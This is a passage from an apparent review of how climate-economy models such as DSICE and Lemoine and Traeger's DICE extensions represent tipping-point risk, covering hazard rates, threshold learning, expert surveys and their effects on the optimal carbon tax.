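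The survey can't distinguish a state hazard from a step hazard because all three of its warming corridors end in 2200. A corridor with twice the warming therefore has twice the degrees and about twice the degree-years, so both hazards predict the same pattern of answers. To tell them apart, a survey would have to ask about the same warming at different speeds, or about different end dates. A survey that asks for the probability of an AI catastrophe by a single date has the same limitation.

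An older survey by Nordhaus did vary the speed of warming. He asked 19 people for the probability of a permanent loss of a quarter of world output. Lontzek and colleagues report that the average answer was 12.1 percent if warming reached 6 °C in 2175 and 17.5 percent if it did so in 2090. Neither a pure state hazard nor a pure step hazard would make the faster path riskier. The respondents apparently thought speed was dangerous in itself, perhaps because societies would have less time to adapt. Speed may also matter for physical reasons. Lam and Majszak describe simulations by Lohmann and Ditlevsen (2021) in which the Atlantic circulation collapses because fresh water enters the ocean too quickly, though the same amount would be safe if it arrived slowly.

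The estimates varied even more with the choice of respondents than with the speed of warming. For 3 °C of warming by 2090, three natural scientists gave an average probability of 12.3 percent, and eight economists from outside environmental economics gave 0.4 percent. Later modellers often used the overall average of 4.8 percent. One group used that average to fit a hazard rate that rises with warming to the power of 1.5.

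### Thresholds from physical evidence

Since these surveys, climate scientists have put more effort into estimating the temperature at which each system tips. Armstrong McKay and colleagues (2022) reviewed evidence from past climates, observations and models, and gave a range for each threshold. Their range for the Greenland ice sheet is 0.8 to 3 °C above the preindustrial level, with a best estimate of 1.5 °C. Their range for the Atlantic overturning circulation is 1.4 to 8 °C, but they have low confidence in it, as Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025) point out in *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action*.

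*Tipping points ahead?* (2022) notes that scientists first expected tipping at more than 5 °C of warming, while recent climate reports put critical thresholds as low as 1 to 2 °C. A rate calibrated to expert beliefs from 2006 may therefore be too low for some of the five events, though we would need a new survey to estimate by how much.

A modeller can turn threshold ranges into probabilities without asking anyone for a probability. *Achieving net zero greenhouse gas emissions critical to limit climate tipping risks* (2024) does this for the two ice sheets, the Amazon and the Atlantic circulation. For each temperature path, the researchers run a simple model of the four systems with 11,000 combinations of thresholds, transition times and interactions. The tipping risk is the share of runs in which at least one system has tipped. However, the modeller still has to decide how likely each value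 within a range is. *Towards the incorporation of tipping elements in global climate risk management* (2018) replaced bell-shaped distributions for the thresholds of Greenland and Arctic sea ice with flat ones, and the probabilities of crossing them changed. The interactions also involve judgment. A related model of tipping cascades by Wunderling and colleagues (2021) takes the strength of the links between systems from the survey by Kriegler and colleagues.

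A threshold range also differs from a hazard rate because, with a threshold, only new warming adds risk, as in Tsur and Zemel's model. Lontzek and colleagues reject this as too restrictive because it rules out tipping in years when temperatures fall. Some physical evidence supports them. Kopp and colleagues cite a climate model in which the Atlantic circulation sometimes collapses and sometimes survives under identical emissions, so even perfect knowledge of that model's physics would give only a probability of collapse. Ritchie, Huntingford and Cox (2025) argue in *Climate tipping is not instantaneous* that a system that crosses its threshold does not necessarily tip, since the time it spends beyond the threshold matters, which makes the risk closer to a state hazard than to a step hazard.

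### Can data predict a tipping date?

The risk of a collapse of the Atlantic circulation, for example, remains unsettled. The IPCC used to call an abrupt collapse before 2100 "very unlikely". In its 2021 report it had only "medium confidence" that this would not happen, although none of the latest climate models showed a collapse. In 2025, Baker and colleagues tested 34 climate models under extreme conditions and found that the circulation weakened but never stopped completely, because winds over the Southern Ocean kept drawing deep water to the surface. But Drijfhout and colleagues, also in 2025, studied simulations that continue past 2100 and found that the northern part of the circulation later shut down in many of them.

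Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen (2023) tried to predict from observations when the Atlantic circulation will collapse. A system close to a threshold recovers more slowly from small disturbances, so its fluctuations become larger and last longer. Direct measurements of the circulation began only in 2004, so they looked for this pattern in North Atlantic sea-surface temperatures since 1870 as a stand-in. Extrapolating the trend, they predicted a collapse around the middle of this century, with a 95 percent range from 2025 to 2095. Taken at face value, their result makes a collapse almost certain by 2100, while DSICE gives only a 13.5 percent chance that at least one of its five events will have begun by then.

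Ben-Yami and colleagues (2024) replied that nobody can predict such a date from the historical record. The prediction assumes that the circulation follows a simple mathematical model and that a patch of sea-surface temperature represents the whole system. It also depends on old measurements with large gaps, which different datasets fill in different ways. When they varied the assumptions and datasets, the predicted date moved far too much to be useful. Their position seems stronger, because the range of 2025 to 2095 accounts for statistical error but not for doubts about the assumptions. Their reply does not make a collapse less likely, but without a reliable date, the modeller's hazard rate still comes mostly from judgment.

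### Pindyck's criticism

The economist Robert Pindyck has argued since 2013 that integrated assessment models are close to useless for policy because they make guesses look like knowledge. He mainly criticises the damage function and the discount rate, for which modellers can choose almost any values they like. He also complains that the models are little help in understanding catastrophes. Hazard rates can also make guesses look like knowledge, even though they seem to address his complaint about catastrophes. For example, a probability given as 63.78 percent is based on the judgments of sixteen scientists who disagree about the Atlantic circulation and ten who disagree about the Amazon.

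Modellers usually defend their assumptions with sensitivity analysis. Lontzek and colleagues solve their model for all 32 combinations of four transition times, four levels of damage and two hazard rates, so readers can see how much the carbon price depends on each. This works well for the transition time and the damage, which they vary by factors of 100 and 8. It is less convincing for the hazard rate, because they try only 0.0025 and 0.0045, although their own conversion gives values as low as 0.001. They also assume a linear hazard in every case.

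Sensitivity analysis also cannot show how a planner would act if unsure of the hazard rate. Cai distinguishes risk, where the modeller knows the probability distribution, from uncertainty about a parameter whose true value is fixed but unknown. In each of the 32 runs, the planner faces only risk. It treats the rate as certain and does nothing to guard against error in it. Lam and Majszak go further and describe some tipping points as cases of "deep uncertainty", where experts cannot agree even on the right model or the possible outcomes. Runs with different values of b do not cover that case.

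Still, leaving the hazard rate out of a model is also a guess, because it sets the rate to zero. Kriegler and colleagues' lower bound of 16 percent for the medium corridor is hard to reconcile with zero, even after allowing for self-selection. Pindyck would not disagree. He proposes asking directly for plausible probabilities of catastrophe and working from those, and he objects to the modeling built on top of them. The rate of 0.0025 is best read as a rough guess at the scale of the risk, perhaps right to within a factor of five, and a result that depends on its exact value deserves little trust.

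### Is "tipping point" a useful term?

Kopp and colleagues object to the term "tipping point." In popular use, it means a change that is both abrupt and self-sustaining, but the systems it is applied to often lack one or both of these features. The loss of an ice sheet is self-amplifying and irreversible but takes centuries. The loss of Arctic summer sea ice, the first tipping point that climate scientists proposed, seems to be neither self-amplifying nor irreversible. Researchers now also apply the term to migration, electric cars and food waste.

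Kopp and colleagues argue that talk of "tipping points" does practical harm. The word "point" suggests a precise threshold, and some people mistake the Paris Agreement's 1.5 °C target, a political benchmark, for a physical threshold. Scientists may lose credibility if the world passes 1.5 °C and nothing dramatic happens. Kopp and colleagues would prefer researchers to say which features a change has, and to use the phrase "unknown-likelihood, high-impact" for outcomes whose odds nobody can estimate.

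Timothy Lenton, who helped establish the term "tipping point" in climate science and co-authored the DSICE paper, disagrees with the critique. In Mother Jones' *Why Describing Climate Shifts as “Tipping Points” May Backfire*, he says that tipping points are real and well established, that the critique could give readers the impression that they don't exist, and that it misrepresents his efforts to define the term.

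Both sides can be right, since they mainly disagree about whether one label should cover such different things, but grouping them together matters in hazard models. The single tipping event in DSICE stands for any one of the five in the survey, and its default transition time is 50 years, which Lontzek and colleagues justify with the example of the Amazon. But the experts thought the Greenland ice sheet was at least as likely to tip, and Lontzek and colleagues themselves say its transition would take more than 300 years. The rate of 0.0025 therefore includes the chance of a very slow event, while the model applies the damage at the speed of a much faster one. Because slower damage justifies a smaller carbon tax, this mismatch probably makes the tax too high for any given level of final damage. Using separate hazard rates and transition times for each system would avoid the problem but require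 more estimates from the same few experts.

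## Simulations with a threshold of unknown location

A modeller can also assume that the climate tips at a fixed but unknown temperature. The risk in any year is then the chance that the year's warming crosses that threshold. Derek Lemoine and Christian Traeger built this idea into DICE in a series of papers between 2011 and 2016. Two older models had already included parts of it.

### Two early models

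Gjerde, Grepperud and Kverndokk (1999), in *Optimal climate policy under the possibility of a catastrophe*, added a random catastrophe to the ordinary damage from warming. The planner does not know whether it will happen, and higher emissions make it more likely. In a 1998 draft, they assumed that the planner knows how much welfare the catastrophe would destroy, and that the loss recurs in every later period. They concluded that the possibility of a catastrophe is a major argument for cutting emissions, even if gradual warming did no harm. They also calculated what probability of catastrophe and what discount rate would make stabilising emissions the best policy.

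Keller, Bolker and Bradford (2004), in *Uncertain climate thresholds and optimal economic growth*, modelled the collapse of the ocean's overturning circulation. The collapse occurs when atmospheric carbon dioxide passes a critical level, so its date depends on the emissions path, and it permanently shifts the damage function. The planner is unsure of both the critical level and the damage but can learn about them. Even small damages can justify large emission cuts in this model. In an earlier paper, Keller, Tan and colleagues put the loss needed to justify such cuts at less than 1 percent of world output. However, uncertainty about the critical level and the damage could reduce the cuts worth making in the near term.

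Both models approximate the harm from tipping with a penalty or a new damage curve. In *Watch Your Step*, Lemoine and Traeger (2014) instead have tipping change the climate equations, and the planner then chooses a new policy. The loss from tipping, V₁ − V₂ in the earlier notation, therefore depends on how much carbon is in the air when tipping occurs and how well the planner can adapt.

### How a safe step changes the odds

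In the 2012 version of the model, Lemoine and Traeger assume that the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between the highest temperature reached so far and some upper limit. The hazard over the next period is the share of that range that the coming warming will cover:

h = (T_new − T_old) / (T_max − T_old)

Here T_old is the highest temperature so far, T_new is the temperature one period later, and T_max is the upper limit. The hazard is zero if T_new is no higher than T_old.

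Suppose the threshold lies somewhere between 1.5 and 5 °C. Warming from 1.5 to 2 °C covers 0.5 of those 3.5 degrees, so the climate tips with probability 0.5/3.5, or 14 percent. If the climate doesn't tip, the planner learns that everything up to 2 °C is safe. That leaves 3 degrees, and the next half degree carries a risk of 0.5/3, or 17 percent. If warming stops at 2 °C, the risk is zero from then on.

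If the planet warms by half a degree without crossing the threshold, the planner's best guess of the threshold rises from 3.25 to 3.5 °C. But the expected distance to it shrinks from 1.75 to 1.5 degrees, and the next half degree is riskier. Seen from the start, each half degree still has the same 14 percent chance of crossing the threshold, because the second step's 17 percent risk applies only to the 86 percent of cases that are still safe, and 17 percent of 86 percent is 14 percent.

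This is a pure step hazard, with b(x) = 1/(T_max − x), so the speed of warming makes no difference.

The upper limit strongly affects the risk that the formula gives. In the example, the step from 4 to 4.5 °C carries a 50 percent risk and the last half degree is certain to tip the climate, only because the modeller has ruled out a threshold above 5 °C. Wiskich (2019) uses the same rule in *The optimal carbon tax with a tipping climate and peak temperature*, and notes that the best carbon tax goes to infinity as the temperature nears the limit, which he calls an artefact of the assumption.

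Lemoine and Traeger set their limit at 4.27 °C, which makes the expected threshold 2.5 °C as seen from 2005. They defend 2.5 °C as consistent with the political goal of staying below 2 °C and with an assessment of when large-scale risks become severe. The figure is a judgment, much like the 63.78 percent behind the rate in DSICE. The model allows for the possibility that no threshold matters, because even a planner who ignores tipping never warms the planet beyond 3.33 °C, and the formula gives a 27 percent chance that the threshold lies above that.

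### Two kinds of regime shift

In each run the planner faces one kind of tipping point and knows in advance what effect crossing it would have. In the first kind, the climate becomes more sensitive to carbon dioxide. Thawing permafrost might release methane, for example, or retreating ice might leave darker ground that absorbs more sunlight. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air then warms the planet by 4, 5 or 6 °C in the long run, instead of the 3 °C in DICE. In the second kind, the oceans, soils and forests absorb less carbon, which reduces the flow of carbon dioxide out of the atmosphere by 25, 50 or 75 percent.

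Without tipping points, the best carbon tax in 2015 is about $10 per tonne of carbon dioxide. The strongest rise in sensitivity increases it to $13.50, and the strongest weakening of the sinks to $14. The table shows the best path for later years, as long as the climate does not tip. The last column applies the uniform distribution to the peak temperature.

| Possible tipping point | Peak warming | Peak carbon dioxide (parts per million) | Chance of crossing the threshold |
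|---|---|---|---|
| None considered | 3.3 °C | 637 | 73%, if one exists after all |
| Sensitivity rises to 4 °C | 3.0 °C | 592 | 64% |
| Sensitivity rises to 6 °C | 2.8 °C | 560 | 58% |
| Sinks weaken by 25% | 3.2 °C | 617 | 70% |
| Sinks weaken by 75% | 3.0 °C | 588 | 64% |

The largest reduction in peak warming is 0.5 °C, which is also the maximum in the published article. Even under the model's optimal policy, the planner is more likely than not to tip the climate, partly because the planner doesn't know where the threshold is. In *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Integrated Assessment of Climate Change*, an earlier version with a simpler climate, Lemoine and Traeger (2011) also simulated a planner who knew the threshold temperature. That planner never crossed a threshold at 2.5 °C or above.

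The two kinds of tipping point have their largest proportional effects on the carbon tax at different times. If climate sensitivity rises while there is still little carbon in the air, the planner can avoid most of the extra warming by cutting emissions sharply. Once a lot of carbon has accumulated, even sharp cuts come too late, because the carbon already in the air now traps more heat. This kind of tipping therefore becomes more expensive as carbon accumulates, and its proportional effect on the tax peaks shortly after 2100. Weaker carbon sinks do harm even at low concentrations, because land and ocean may release carbon for a time whatever the planner does about emissions. Since an early crossing is also costly, the tax rises more in the near term, and the proportional effect peaks around 2050.

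Lemoine and Traeger also break down the increase in the tax. The largest part comes from later periods, because a tonne emitted today warms the planet for decades and changes the odds of tipping in all those periods. The marginal hazard effect, which is the extra chance of tipping in the current period, contributes less. The differential welfare impact, which is the extra harm a tonne does if the climate tips in the current period, is too small to plot.

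The size of the increase is uncertain. The 2012 version gives an increase of up to 45 percent in the near-term tax, and Wiskich puts the range in the published article at 25 to 40 percent. With an upper limit of 3 °C instead of 4.27 °C, the 2015 tax reaches $16.50. As the limit rises towards 9 °C, the tax falls back towards its level without tipping. The shape of the distribution may matter as much as the limit. Wiskich tested a case where the chance of having crossed the threshold grows with the square of further warming, so that the first tenths of a degree carry little risk. This removed most of the portion of the tax that reflects the planner's influence on the odds of crossing.

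### Where the temperature settles

Because the hazard disappears when warming stops, the planner may do best to hold the temperature at the highest level known to be safe, as in Tsur and Zemel's theory. In DSICE, the hazard persists at a constant temperature, so the planner cannot remove it by stopping warming.

Lemoine and Traeger find that whether the best policy holds the temperature constant depends on how quickly the temperature responds to emissions. When they remove the lag between carbon and warming, the best policy holds it constant for most of a century. With the lag, the temperature peaks only after the carbon concentration has begun to fall. Holding the temperature at its peak would require letting emissions rise again, which is rarely worthwhile. A tonne emitted now also has little effect on next year's temperature, so there is less reason to stop exactly at the boundary.

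Wiskich gets a long plateau even with a lag. In his main simulation, the temperature stays at its peak from about 2110 to 2230 if the climate has not tipped. But he assumes that tipping multiplies the damage from warming more than thirtyfold, while the sensitivity shifts in Lemoine and Traeger raise that damage by 80 to 300 percent. The larger increase in damage is probably one reason for the difference.

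The lag also means that a government cannot eliminate the hazard by ending emissions, because warming continues after they stop. *Climate Tipping Points and Solar Geoengineering* (Heutel, Moreno Cruz and Shayegh, 2015) emphasises this "committed warming" and adds solar geoengineering, which deliberately reflects sunlight away from the Earth, to a DICE model with tipping points. Geoengineering cools the planet sooner than emission cuts do, and a planner who may use it freely avoids most of the tipping risk. If it is banned, the optimal carbon tax is twice as high.

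### Several tipping points at once

Lemoine and Traeger later dropped the simplifying assumption that the planet has only one threshold. *Tipping the Climate Dominoes* (2014), their conference draft, combines three tipping points. One raises climate sensitivity to 5 °C, another halves the rate at which carbon is removed from the air, and the third makes damage grow with the cube of temperature instead of the square. Lemoine and Traeger have to solve the planner's problem eight times, once for each combination of tipping events that may already have happened.

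Each threshold has its own uniform distribution with an upper limit of 7.8 °C, which is higher than in the single-threshold model and makes each event less likely. Because there are three possible events, the planner still expects the first at 2.5 °C. At any given temperature, the three events are independent. A first event can make the others more likely only by increasing warming, as weaker sinks and higher sensitivity do.

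The best carbon tax in 2015 rises from $5.70 to $11 per tonne of carbon dioxide when the planner takes all three thresholds into account. Alone, the damage event adds $2.40, the rise in sensitivity $1.50 and the weaker sinks $1.10. These add up to $5.00, so interactions account for only about 30 cents of the increase. By 2050, the combined increase is 30 percent larger than the sum of the separate ones. Most of the interaction is between sensitivity and damage, since extra warming does more harm when damage grows with the cube of temperature. A tax that helps avoid one threshold also helps avoid the other two, which makes the combined increase smaller than it would otherwise be.

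Peak warming falls from almost 4 °C to just below 3 °C. Their published article, *Economics of tipping the climate dominoes* (2016), reports similar results, with a tax nearly twice as high and peak warming about 1 °C lower. It also reports that the tipping points raise the cost of delaying the best policy until mid-century by nearly 150 percent.

Two things limit what we can conclude from the doubled tax. First, the draft removes an allowance for catastrophes, which Nordhaus included in the DICE damage function and which made up about half of the damage at 1 °C. This avoids counting tipping twice, but it also lowers the baseline tax. The doubled tax of $11 is hardly higher than the $10 that the 2012 model gave with no tipping points, although the two versions differ in other ways. Second, the model leaves out direct physical links between tipping points, such as meltwater from Greenland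 slowing the Atlantic circulation, which would connect the thresholds even without further warming. The small interaction found in 2015 therefore only partly eases Muttoni's worry that one tipping point would trigger the next.

### Distrust of the odds

So far, the planner has assumed that the threshold's location is uniformly distributed, though no one has good evidence for this. Lemoine and Traeger therefore also run the model with an ambiguity-averse planner, who gives the bad outcome more weight than its probability alone would justify.

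Extreme ambiguity aversion raises the carbon tax by 6 percent in 2015 and 12 percent in 2050 in the middle case of higher sensitivity, and by 6 and 7 percent in the middle case of weaker sinks. Peak warming changes by less than 0.2 °C. In a later article on ambiguity, Lemoine and Traeger (2016) again find that the tax rises only slightly.

When tipping is unlikely in the coming year, a planner who dreads it will pay more to reduce the risk further. If tipping were probable and hard to prevent, the same planner might prefer to save the money for afterwards, when it would be needed more. In climate models, the yearly hazard is low enough that the planner spends more on prevention.

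A planner can do more harm by holding a wrong belief about where the threshold lies than by failing to distrust that belief. Lowering the threshold's upper limit to 3 °C increases the tax much more than the most extreme ambiguity aversion does. More ambiguity aversion doesn't correct a wrong distribution, because it only adds weight to the bad outcome within that distribution.

### When the effects arrive late

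The learning rule assumes that the climate changes as soon as it crosses the threshold and that the planner notices at once. Lemoine and Traeger acknowledge that their tipping points are extreme cases in this respect. Ice sheets take centuries to melt, so if Greenland's ice sheet crossed its threshold this year, next year's measurements might look much the same, and the planner would wrongly count the step as safe.

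In the earlier example, the threshold lies between 1.5 and 5 °C. If the planet warms from 1.5 to 2 °C in 25 years and the effects of tipping take another 25 years to appear, a planner at 2 °C will have seen nothing unusual even if the climate has tipped. The chance that it has tipped is still 14 percent. If warming then stops, the learning rule gives a risk of zero, but the effects have about a 0.6 percent chance of appearing in each of the next 25 years. To an observer, this looks like a state hazard, even though the underlying risk came from each step of warming.

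The delay also changes the estimated risk of further warming. A planner who knew that the climate had not yet tipped would put the risk of tipping it with the next half degree at 17 percent. Without that knowledge, the estimate is 14 percent, because the climate may have tipped already and cannot tip again. This slightly weakens the reason to avoid new warming, but the planner must also allow for the possibility that every tonne emitted is already doing the greater damage of a tipped climate.

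Wiskich tests the extreme case, in which the planner never finds out whether the climate has tipped. The carbon tax, measured as a share of output, starts at about the same level as with immediate learning but falls more slowly. In his model, learning late therefore justifies a higher tax in later decades. However, he varies only what the planner knows. The damage still begins as soon as the climate tips, and delaying it would itself justify a lower tax.

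In a footnote to their 2011 version, Lemoine and Traeger say that the effect of a lag would depend on when the policymaker learns of the crossing and whether its effects are irreversible from that moment. If Ritchie and colleagues are right that a brief crossing need not tip the system, cooling the planet quickly could still prevent the change, but a planner who mistakes the crossing for a safe step would miss the chance to do so. Missing the signal is expensive even when nothing can be reversed. In the draft on climate dominoes, a policymaker who follows a moderate emissions path and switches to the best policy only when the climate first tips loses $2.7 trillion compared with following the best policy from the start. The loss rises to $3.9 trillion if the policymaker reacts only to the second tipping point.

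Tankov (2025) models a society that does not know how much more carbon it can emit before the climate tips and can detect tipping only through noisy measurements, so false alarms are possible. People are reluctant to cut emissions until they believe that the climate has tipped. The best policy then alternates between periods of strong and weak action as the perceived risk rises and falls, whereas a planner who always knows which past steps were safe follows a smooth path.

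## DSICE: simulations with random tipping and slowly growing damage

Unlike Lemoine and Traeger's model, DSICE separates tipping from the damage that follows. The climate can tip in any year once the planet is warm enough, and the loss of output then grows gradually.

### One year in the model

Lontzek and colleagues describe the state of the world with eight variables. Six come from DICE: the capital stock, the carbon in the atmosphere, the upper ocean and the deep ocean, and the temperatures of the air and the ocean. The other two are I, an indicator that is 0 before the tipping event and 1 after it, and J, the share of output that tipping has destroyed so far.

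Each year, the planner looks at these variables and chooses how much to consume and how far to cut emissions. Climate damage reduces output to the fraction

(1 − I·J) / (1 + π₂T²)

where T is the warming since 1900 and π₂ is a fixed coefficient. At 3 °C, the bottom half of the fraction takes about 2.5 percent of output whether or not the climate has tipped. If J has reached 10 percent, the total loss is about 12 percent.

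The year's emissions then change the carbon stocks and the temperatures, and the model draws at random whether the climate tips. The probability is

p = 1 − exp(−b · max(0, T − 1))

with b = 0.0025, the rate derived from the expert survey. The probability is zero up to 1 °C, about 0.25 percent a year at 2 °C and 0.5 percent at 3 °C. The indicator I is a two-state Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on the current one:

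| This year | Not tipped next year | Tipped next year |
|---|---|---|
| Not tipped | 1 − p | p |
| Tipped | 0 | 1 |

The zero in the bottom row makes the event irreversible. After the event, J rises by the same amount each year until it reaches its maximum. In the default case the maximum is 10 percent and the transition time is 50 years, so the economy loses another 0.2 percent of output each year. Cooling the planet does not stop this rise, so the planner can only influence the probability of the event before it happens.

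### Why DSICE needs a supercomputer

Because DICE is deterministic, a computer can search for the single best path. In DSICE, the planner doesn't know when the climate will tip, so they need a plan that covers every situation that could arise. Lontzek and colleagues compute this plan backwards by assigning a value to each possible state of the world 600 years ahead, finding the best choice for each state one year earlier, and repeating until they reach 2005.

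The number of states grows very quickly with the number of variables. If each of the seven continuous variables could take ten values, there would be 10 million combinations. With two tipping states and 600 years, that makes 12 billion choices to optimise. To reduce the work, Lontzek and colleagues approximate the value of each state with smooth functions. They use one-year steps, although longer steps would need less computation. Cai reports that the ten-year steps of older DICE versions raise the best carbon tax by up to about half.

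In *The Social Cost of Carbon with Economic and Climate Risk*, Cai, Judd and Lontzek (2017) solve a later version with random economic growth. It has nine variables, two of which describe productivity and can take 91 and 19 values respectively. The largest case contains 366 billion optimisation problems, which the Blue Waters supercomputer solved in less than eight hours with 110,688 processor cores. To check the code, they removed all randomness and compared the results with a conventional solution. The two agreed to at least three digits.

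### A 10 percent loss spread over 50 years

If the planner in Lontzek and colleagues' model ignores tipping, the best carbon tax in 2005 is $36.70 per tonne of carbon. The possibility of losing 10 percent of output over 50 years raises it by about half, to $55.60. These taxes are about $10 and $15 per tonne of carbon dioxide.

Lontzek and colleagues point out that the percentage is more informative than the dollar amounts because they built DSICE on the 2007 version of DICE. The 2013 version had faster economic growth and about 25 percent more damage from warming, both of which raise the tax. DICE's climate equations are also uncertain. Cai reports that Folini and colleagues (2025) compared the 2016 version's equations with full climate models and found them miscalibrated.

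The higher tax postpones the expected date of tipping by 20 years, from 2214 to 2234. In the most severe cases that Lontzek and colleagues test, the best policy delays it by more than a century. As a rule of thumb, each extra dollar of tax per tonne of carbon is associated with about one year of delay. The tipping date varies widely across the 10,000 simulated futures. In the earliest, the climate tips in 2022, and in 1 percent of them it has tipped by 2038.

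As soon as the climate tips, the optimal carbon tax drops sharply, even though almost all of the damage is still to come. Before tipping, the tax includes an extra amount to lower the chance of tipping, which is the risk-averting term in the theory section. Afterwards, cutting emissions can no longer prevent or slow the damage from tipping, so only the tax for ordinary damage remains.

### How transition time changes the price

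Lontzek and colleagues' 32 sensitivity runs use transition times of 5, 50, 100 and 500 years and final losses of 2.5, 5, 10 and 20 percent of output. The extra tax roughly doubles when the final loss doubles, and it falls considerably as the transition time grows. It ranges from less than $1 to $129 per tonne of carbon in a chart in Lontzek (2019), *Tipping Point Dynamics in Climate-Economy Systems*. In a separate run with a 30 percent loss, the total tax is about $280.

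A simple calculation shows why slow damage matters less. Suppose that the discount rate exceeds the growth rate of output by 3 percentage points, and that the loss builds up in a straight line over D years. Its present value, as a share of the value of the same loss arriving at once, is

(1 − exp(−0.03·D)) / (0.03·D)

This gives an extra tax of 93 percent for a transition of 5 years, 52 percent for 50 years, 32 percent for 100 years and 7 percent for 500 years. A model with instant damage would therefore give almost twice the extra tax of the 50-year default. Lontzek and colleagues criticize earlier studies, including the one by Gjerde and colleagues, for assuming instant damage.

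The same reasoning applies to the 50-year default, which is much too short for Greenland. At 300 years the share is 11 percent, so the extra tax of $19 would fall to about $4 if Greenland were the only ice or forest at risk.

### Why the extra price grows slowly

Without tipping, the best carbon tax rises from $37 in 2005 to $173 in 2100, or 1.68 percent a year. The extra tax for tipping grows by only 0.81 percent a year on average, and by 0.43 to 0.96 percent in the other tests. This extra tax makes up a third of the total tax in 2005 and less than a fifth in 2100.

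Lontzek and colleagues explain this by comparing emission cuts to insurance. Building a factory raises expected future output, and the planner discounts that gain at the market interest rate. Cutting emissions also makes future output less uncertain. People value lower risk, which is why they buy fire insurance even though premiums exceed the average payout. The planner therefore accepts a lower return on emission cuts, which is equivalent to discounting tipping damage at a lower rate. This makes the tax start higher and rise more slowly.

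Cai and colleagues find some support for this in the later model. They calculate the discount rate at which the present value of the expected future damage from a tonne of carbon equals the model's carbon price. This rate is 3.7 percent a year without tipping and 2.4 percent with it, while the return on capital stays close to 2.7 percent in both cases.

The shapes of the two functions probably matter too. Ordinary damage in DICE grows with the square of warming, so a tonne of carbon does more harm on a warmer planet, and the tax on that damage rises with both temperature and the size of the economy. The tipping hazard rises linearly with warming, so an extra tenth of a degree adds 0.025 percentage points to the yearly risk at both 2 °C and 3 °C. The tax on this risk rises with the size of the economy but not with temperature.

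Another of their tests fits this explanation. When Lontzek and colleagues replace the random event with a steeper damage curve, the extra tax grows faster than the baseline instead of more slowly. They conclude that a steeper curve cannot substitute for a random event, which is true of the curves they tried. But a hazard that rises more steeply than a straight line would probably also make the extra tax grow faster, so the slow growth partly results from the chosen hazard function. Averaging also slows the growth a little, because by 2100 the climate has tipped in 13.5 percent of the simulated futures and the extra tax has disappeared from those.

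### If warming stops at 2 °C

Suppose the world holds warming at 2 °C permanently. In DSICE, the yearly hazard stays at 0.25 percent, so the chance that the climate tips is 22 percent over the next century and 53 percent over three centuries, and it approaches 100 percent in the very long run. If tipping instead depends on a fixed threshold, as in Lemoine and Traeger's model, then reaching 2 °C without tipping means the threshold is higher, and there is no further risk while warming stays at that level.

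Cooling also has different effects in the two models. Removing enough carbon from the air to bring warming down from 2 to 1.5 °C halves the hazard in DSICE but does nothing to prevent tipping in the threshold model.

Lontzek and colleagues say that their hazard is compatible with a threshold as long as the temperature keeps rising, but this holds for only one temperature path at a time. If the planet warms steadily from 1 to 3 °C, DSICE gives a 22 percent chance of tipping when the warming takes 100 years and 39 percent when it takes 200. A fixed threshold, being a step hazard, gives the same chance in both cases. The two models can therefore produce the same forecast for one path and still imply different advice about how fast warming should be allowed to happen.

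The DSICE modellers defend the continuing hazard on physical grounds. Natural fluctuations can tip a system at different times even if the average temperature is the same, and heat already in the system can cause tipping later. They also object to the upper limit in Lemoine and Traeger's model, which makes tipping certain by 4.27 °C. The experts in the survey considered tipping more likely than not, but not certain, if long-term warming reached 4 to 8 °C. At 4.27 °C, the hazard in DSICE is only 0.8 percent a year.

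However, DSICE goes to the other extreme, because its planner learns nothing from experience. After a thousand years at 2 °C without tipping, the planner would still put the hazard at 0.25 percent a year. A planner who was unsure of b would revise it downwards, though slowly. Suppose this planner thinks b is equally likely to be 0.0011 or 0.0058, the values that the low and high expert probabilities gave on the simplified path. A century at 2 °C without tipping would lower the planner's average estimate of b from 0.0035 to 0.0029. The evidence on real ice sheets and currents does not clearly favour either model, so a forecast for a world that stops warming should probably give some weight to both.

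### Two kinds of preference

The 2015 model uses the standard preferences of DICE, in which one number sets both people's risk aversion, or how much they dislike an uncertain outcome, and their willingness to move consumption from one year to another. These preferences therefore can't represent someone who happily saves for a distant retirement but refuses any gamble.

Later versions of DSICE use preferences that the economists Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin proposed in 1989. Leaving out population growth, the value U of the future is

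U = [(1 − β)·c^(1 − 1/ψ) + β·M^(1 − 1/ψ)]^(1/(1 − 1/ψ))

M = [average of (next year's U)^(1 − γ)]^(1/(1 − γ))

Here c is this year's consumption and β is the weight on the future. The planner first replaces the uncertain future with M, the certain outcome that would be equally good. If next year's U is equally likely to be 100 or 80, the average is 90, but M is 88.9 with a risk aversion γ of 2 and 85.2 with a γ of 10. The planner then weighs M against consumption today. ψ measures the willingness to shift consumption over time. With a low ψ, people are reluctant to give up consumption for descendants who will be richer than they are.

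In the standard formula, γ always equals 1/ψ. The 2015 model has γ = 2 and ψ = 0.5. Cai and colleagues test many values but choose γ = 10 and ψ = 1.5 as their main case because these better explain the extra return that investors demand for holding risky shares. Even without any risk, raising ψ from 0.5 to 1.5 increases the 2005 carbon price from $37 to $94 per tonne of carbon, so any comparison between the two versions of DSICE has to allow for the change in ψ.

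### Growth risk and tipping risk together

In the 2017 paper, which preceded Cai and colleagues' 2019 article, productivity changes at random. Good and bad periods can persist for years, and the size of the shocks matches American consumption data. The tipping event is also less predictable than in the 2015 paper. The final loss is 2.3, 5 or 7.7 percent of output with equal probability, and the planner learns which only when the climate tips. The length of the transition varies, with an average of 50 years. The hazard rises by 0.35 percent a year for each degree of warming, instead of 0.25.

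The table gives the social cost of carbon in dollars per tonne of carbon.

| Model | 2005 | Average in 2100 | Exceeded in 10% of futures in 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No risk, ψ = 0.5 | 37 | 180 | – |
| No risk, ψ = 1.5 | 94 | 389 | – |
| Growth risk only | 61 | 357 | 667 |
| Tipping risk only | 188 | 620 | 662 |
| Both risks | 124 | 461 | 844 |

Tipping risk doubles the 2005 price from $94 to $188, although the average loss is only half as large as in the 2015 model. The higher hazard explains some of this, but the new preferences probably explain more.

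Growth risk lowers the price from $94 to $61. A planner who strongly dislikes risk worries about a long period of poor growth, when warming would damage less output because the economy would be smaller. The planner also prepares for such a period by investing 32 percent of output instead of 28. In the limit of extreme risk aversion, the planner acts as if productivity were certain to keep falling, and the price drops to $45.

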